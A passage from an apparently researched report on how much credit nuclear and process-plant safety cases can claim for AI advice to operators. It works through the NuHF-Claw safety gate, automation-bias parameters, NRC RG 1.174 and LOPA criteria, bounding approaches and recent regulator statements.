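Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, go further and use estimates of the operator's state to control what an AI assistant may do. The assistant helps operators follow procedures on the screens of a digital control room. It has four main parts:

- A program links each step of a procedure to the right place on the screens.
- A simulation of human thinking, built with the psychological model ACT-R, predicts how long the operator needs to read, remember and act.
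- A language model estimates the operator's error probability with IDHEAS-ECA.
- A "safety gate" combines these estimates in a Bayesian network.

If the estimated risk is low, the assistant may help with minor navigation between screens. If it is high, the assistant may only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system with graduate students who shut down a simulated gas-cooled reactor. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another, and reports about three hours of data. The predicted times matched recordings of the students' cursor movements, and the predicted workload matched their answers to a questionnaire. The paper also says the system can restrain unsafe recommendations, but reports no test in which the gate stopped bad advice. The system has not yet been tested with control room crews.

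The gate estimates how likely the operator is to make an error, not how likely the advice is to be wrong, so wrong advice to a calm operator could pass as low risk. Linking the advice to written procedures should prevent invented steps, but the advice could still include a real step from the wrong procedure. When the gate detects that an operator is overloaded, that same operator must still approve or reject the suggestion, while *q* is probably low.

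### Trust as a performance-shaping factor

Bui, Khalid and colleagues (*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2026) are adding the operator's trust in the AI and the AI's transparency to IDHEAS-ECA as performance-shaping factors. They focus on maintenance, where an AI predicts how pipes will degrade and recommends what to do. They plan to measure human error rates on a reactor simulator at different levels of trust and transparency, use the results to weight the two factors, and calculate the effect on the plant's accident risk. They have designed the experiments but have no quantitative risk results yet.

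Greater trust increases errors after wrong advice but reduces them after right advice, and Bui and colleagues recognise that both too little and too much trust can do harm. The experiments would therefore have to yield separate trust weights for right and wrong advice, and IDHEAS-ECA would have to allow a factor that improves performance.

Trust also depends on the AI's past performance. A dynamic network could represent this with an arrow from the advice in one period to the operator's trust in the next. The network could predict whether a more accurate AI would lead to more failures, as in the thought experiment, but only after somebody has measured how quickly operators' trust grows and how much less they check as it grows.

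## How much credit a safety case can give to AI advice

Plant owners may have to decide whether to use an AI adviser long before anyone has measured how operators' trust in it grows. They also have to decide how much credit to claim for it in the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough to run. Credit is the reduction in accident frequency that an analyst may claim for a safeguard.

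Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and the automatic backup fails once in 100 demands. If both fail, only the operator can prevent core damage. The table uses the operator failure probabilities from the event tree of an advised decision, where good advice is wrong 1% of the time and poor advice 5%.

| Operator | Calculation | Accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| takes no action | 0.01 × 0.01 | 100 |
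| acts without advice | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.020 | 2.0 |
| has good advice | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.015 | 1.5 |
| has poor advice | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.035 | 3.5 |

A safety case can credit the operator with preventing 98 accidents per million years, and good advice with preventing another 0.5. Even perfect advice could prevent only 2.0 beyond the operator's 98, while poor advice can add more than 2.0.

### The criteria for US reactors

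When the owner of a US reactor wants to change something on which its licence depends, a PSA can support the request. NRC's *RG 1.174*, a regulatory guide, gives criteria for the change in core damage frequency, which is how often the plant should expect an accident that damages the reactor core. In accidents per million reactor-years, they are:

| Change in core damage frequency | NRC's response |
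|---|---|
| clear decrease | the change meets the criterion |
| increase of less than 1 | NRC will consider it without a calculation of the plant's total |
| increase of 1 to 10 | NRC will consider it only if the total is below 100 |
| increase of more than 10 | NRC will not normally consider it |

In the example, good advice prevents 0.5 accidents per million years and poor advice adds 1.5, an increase that falls in the third row. But the criteria apply to the whole plant, and operators would use the adviser in many accident sequences. If the plant had ten sequences like this one, poor advice would add 15 accidents per million years, and NRC would not normally consider the change.

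The corresponding limits for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early are ten times stricter. If every accident in this sequence caused such a release, the increase of 1.5 alone would exceed the upper limit of 1.

The NRC says that owners can usually demonstrate a decrease in risk without a detailed calculation, by explaining what contributes to the risk and how the change affects it. Such an explanation is easy to give for a larger battery or an extra pump but much harder for an AI adviser, because the same system can lower or raise the accident frequency depending on its accuracy and on how operators respond.

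Meeting the numerical criteria is not enough, because their boundaries are deliberately approximate and NRC also asks whether a change would make human errors significantly more likely or introduce a new cause of simultaneous failures. An AI adviser could do both. Owners must also look for harms that the PSA leaves out, such as extra work for operators.

### Layers of protection in process plants

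Chemical plants and refineries often use a simpler method, layers of protection analysis (LOPA). It multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by a failure probability for each independent layer. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) lists what a layer needs to earn credit. The layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and big, fast and strong enough for the job. The plant must maintain it, validate its claimed failure probability, and document and periodically audit all of this. Human error rates are hard to measure at a single site, which is one reason some companies give no credit for human action.

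When a safety case takes credit for an operator's response to an alarm, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 0.1 as the usual failure probability. With this value, the reactor sequence would have 10 accidents per million years instead of 2.0. The alarm also has to be independent of whatever started the accident, so the two must not share sensors, input cards or communication networks.

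A safety case cannot count an AI as a separate layer of protection if it reads the same sensors as the alarm. Suppose that the response fails in 10 of 100 demands, twice because a faulty sensor keeps the alarm silent and eight times because the operator makes a mistake. The AI cannot prevent the two sensor failures. If its advice is right whenever the sensors work, and corrects half of the operator's mistakes, six failures remain and the failure probability is 0.06. An analyst who treated the AI as a separate layer with its own failure probability of 0.1 would claim 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, one-sixth of the correct value.

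Separate sensors would help with the first two failures, but the AI would still act only through the operator, so it could only improve the existing layer. LOPA credits usually come in powers of ten, so lowering the layer's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.06 would earn no extra credit. To earn another factor of ten, operators would have to correct 90% of their wrong judgements, even if the AI's advice were always right. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 64% of their wrong judgements when the advice was right.

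A plant could still try to validate a lower failure probability for the whole response. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) compares ways to validate human responses, including expert judgement based on operators' frequent practice in troubleshooting. Drills are another way. They suit advised decisions because they test the operator and the AI together. An analyst who knows how often the pair fails does not need separate values for *a*, *q* and *r*.

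It is difficult to run enough drills to justify credit for AI advice. About 300 drills without a failure would support a claim that the failure probability is no higher than 0.01. To have an 80% chance of showing that advice lowers the failure probability from 0.020 to 0.015, the plant would need about 10,800 drills with the adviser and another 10,800 without it.

### Ranges instead of single values

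Few plants could run that many drills, so most analysts will have to work with uncertain values. NRC compares its criteria with the mean of the possible results. If an analyst thinks the adviser is equally likely to be the good one or the poor one, the mean failure probability is 0.025, and the sequence leads to 2.5 accidents per million years. That increase of 0.5 is small enough for NRC to consider, but it doesn't justify any credit for the advice. The analyst would have to be more than 75% sure that the adviser was the good one for the advice to reduce the mean failure probability.

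Using the mean failure probability can understate the risk when the same uncertain value appears twice in a sequence. Suppose an accident happens only if the operator fails at two decisions made with AI advice, and the failures are independent once the adviser's quality is known. The adviser is either good at both decisions or poor at both, so the probability of an accident is the average of 0.015² and 0.035², which is 0.000725. This is 16% higher than the 0.000625 obtained by squaring the mean, 0.025. The NRC calls this a state-of-knowledge correlation and expects analysts to account for it or show that it is unimportant.

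A mean also doesn't show which assumptions matter. The next table shows accidents per million years in the reactor sequence for different values of *a* and *q*, with h = 0.02 and r = 0.5. Advice helps only where the rate is below 2.0.

| a | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.65 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
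| 0.1 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The 0.25 is the lower limit for the least experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and the 0.65 comes from the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, the result is 4.7 or 2.8, depending on which value is used.

*PSA Integration* attributes most of the uncertainty in such results to the AI's reliability and the operator's automation bias, which correspond roughly to *a* and *q*. This holds when the adviser is inaccurate. At *a* = 0.05, moving *q* from 0.25 to 0.9 changes the result by 3.2 accidents per million years, while moving *r* from 0.31 to 0.64, the range between lay people and physicians, changes it by only 0.6. At *a* = 0.01, however, *q* and *r* each change it by about 0.6. The credit a safety case can give to an accurate adviser therefore depends as much on whether operators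 accept good advice as on whether they reject bad advice.

The NRC expects owners to show that reasonable alternative assumptions would not significantly change the assessment. It defines a reasonable alternative as one that experts broadly accept and that has at least as sound a technical basis as the assumption in use. This definition works badly for *q* because nobody has measured *q* for reactor crews and there is no accepted value. An analyst could use the definition to dismiss almost any inconvenient value. Testing the whole range that experiments have found in other professions would be safer.

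### Whether advice still helps under pessimistic values

Because data are lacking, *PSA Integration* recommends a bounding approach, in which the analyst chooses pessimistic values for the AI's reliability and for automation bias and checks whether advice still helps. An accurate AI does not justify a more optimistic *q*, since Stein cites evidence that experts check less even when a system is highly accurate.

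With q = 0.25 and r = 0.31, advice helps an operator with h = 0.02 only if *a* is below about 0.0084. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the adviser would have to handle about 360 representative demands without an error. The approach is useful because it replaces three unknown values with one test that developers can run.

Assuming a high human error probability, *h*, makes the adviser look better. The poor adviser, for example, would seem to help an operator with h = 0.1 but harms one with h = 0.02. Analysts often choose a high *h* to be cautious, but to be cautious about the adviser's credit they should calculate it with a low *h*, even if the rest of the PSA uses a high one.

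Relying on the bound can lead a plant to reject a useful aid. If *a* is 0.02 and operators respond to advice as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did, the aid would reduce accidents from 2.0 to 1.4 per million years. With the pessimistic *q* and *r*, the calculated rate is 2.9, and a plant that rejected the aid on this basis would lose that reduction.

Part of the problem is that the pessimistic values are unlikely to occur together, because people with a *q* as low as 0.25 would probably also accept most right advice. A more plausible bound is an operator who cannot tell right advice from wrong (*q* + *r* = 1). Advice helps such an operator whenever *a* is below *h*. For *h* = 0.02, about 150 representative demands without an error would be enough evidence that *a* is below *h*.

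This milder bound fails if operators do worse than chance, for instance because the adviser's errors are unusually persuasive. In the experiments that measured both values, the two summed to more than 1, but none tested reactor crews.

No bound on *a*, *q* or *r* covers an accident sequence that is missing from the tree. Suppose unneeded advice during normal operation leads operators to shut down both the cooling and its backup once in 30,000 years. If they then have a 0.015 probability of failing to recover, this adds 0.5 accidents per million years, which cancels the entire credit for good advice.

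The NRC calls this kind of gap completeness uncertainty and says its size is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. An owner can extend the analysis, accept stricter criteria or argue that the missing sequences are unimportant. With an AI adviser, the owner can sometimes remove a sequence directly. Making the system unable to display advice during normal operation eliminates this one.

### No credit, limited credit or full credit

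Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research for the British nuclear regulator, distinguishes three claims that can be made about an AI component in a safety case. The first is that the plant can tolerate any failure of the AI, the second is that other equipment or people will prevent its failures from causing harm, and the third is that the AI reduces other risks by more than the risk it adds. Full credit for advice depends on the third claim, and the calculation has to show that the advice prevents more accidents than it causes.

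A safety case that claims no credit for an adviser's benefits can still underestimate risk, because the advice may also do harm. An owner who installs an adviser and leaves the operator's failure probability at 0.020 is assuming that the advice does no net harm, and needs evidence for that too.

An owner can also claim credit for a confined function, in which the system withholds its advice in accidents unlike its tests. Suppose the adviser is wrong in 1% of the accidents that resemble its tests, which make up 60% of the total, and in 11% of the others. If it advised in all of them, its average error probability would be 5%, the same as the poor adviser's.

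| Option | Accidents per million years in the safety case | Actual accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| no adviser | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| adviser installed, no credit | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| credit for familiar accidents, advice withheld in others | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| full credit, based on tests of familiar accidents | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The confined version receives partial credit, but it is the only one of the three installed versions whose claim matches the result.

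The benefit of AI advice depends on the system recognising unfamiliar accidents and withholding its advice. If it failed to do so in one of every six such accidents, the benefit would vanish. Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. It also warns that the "confidence value" some models attach to an answer is not a probability and should not be used in reliability calculations. An analyst therefore cannot claim credit just because the system gives advice only when its confidence is high.

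It may be easier to limit the adviser's tasks than the situations in which it is used. Adelard considers a system that finds the right document easier to justify than one that recommends an action, because operators can usually verify information in another way. A safety case might give a small credit for the time saved in finding the right page of a procedure, without making any claim about diagnosis.

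Tight limits on an AI's outputs are not enough to justify using it. Adelard points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe in the same role. The owner still has to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 an NRC official said the agency was working out what applicants would have to show to prove AI safe and secure enough, and whether it needed a single guide on the subject (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). In November 2026 NRC still relied on its 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which found them generally sufficient for AI but in need of clarification in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps, and these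 affect *q* and *r* most. If the present framework is sufficient, an adviser has to meet the same criteria as any other change to the plant. Bye also argues that the requirements should not depend on the technology.

British law sets goals instead of detailed rules, and owners have to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explored what this means for AI in workshops with industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarises the findings but is not a formal regulatory position. The Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, which also regulates chemical plants, contributed to it.

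One of the systems discussed would watch sludge from nuclear waste drop, estimate how runny it is and recommend how far to fill a storage container. Qualified staff would make the final decision. Another system would identify waste items for sorting, and a separate radiation detector would check those items. The identification system was about 80% accurate so far, while the existing manual process made no sorting errors that sent waste to the wrong place. ONR found no fundamental reason why such designs could not fit the existing rules. In some of the examples, the AI had only a minor role and other steps partly made up for its failures, so the safety case relied on it less.

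ONR says that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails. Where the AI's reliability is very uncertain, ONR recommends starting with strict controls, some of which owners could relax as evidence accumulates. A safety case could then give AI advice more credit with experience, provided that the evidence includes regular tests of whether operators still catch wrong advice. ONR also says that safety cases should consider how relying on AI affects staff skills over the long term.

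ONR is more cautious in its summary of the research it commissioned. It reports that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have serious consequences, although combining AI with conventional technology makes many uses possible. ONR now sees signs that suitable system designs may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some applications.

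NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a project in which regulators and technical bodies from seven countries considered AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Participants similarly concluded that explaining an AI's output is not enough where the safety implications are high, and that several layers of defence remain essential. They asked for common guidance on testing AI and on the practical limits of its use. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) describes a later workshop on AI for maintenance planning, both under human supervision and fully autonomous.

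These statements favour limited functions backed by conventional protection, but they give no failure probability that an analyst could claim for AI advice. LOPA usually assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an alarm response, but that figure comes from practice without an AI adviser. An owner who wants to claim a lower probability has to supply the evidence.
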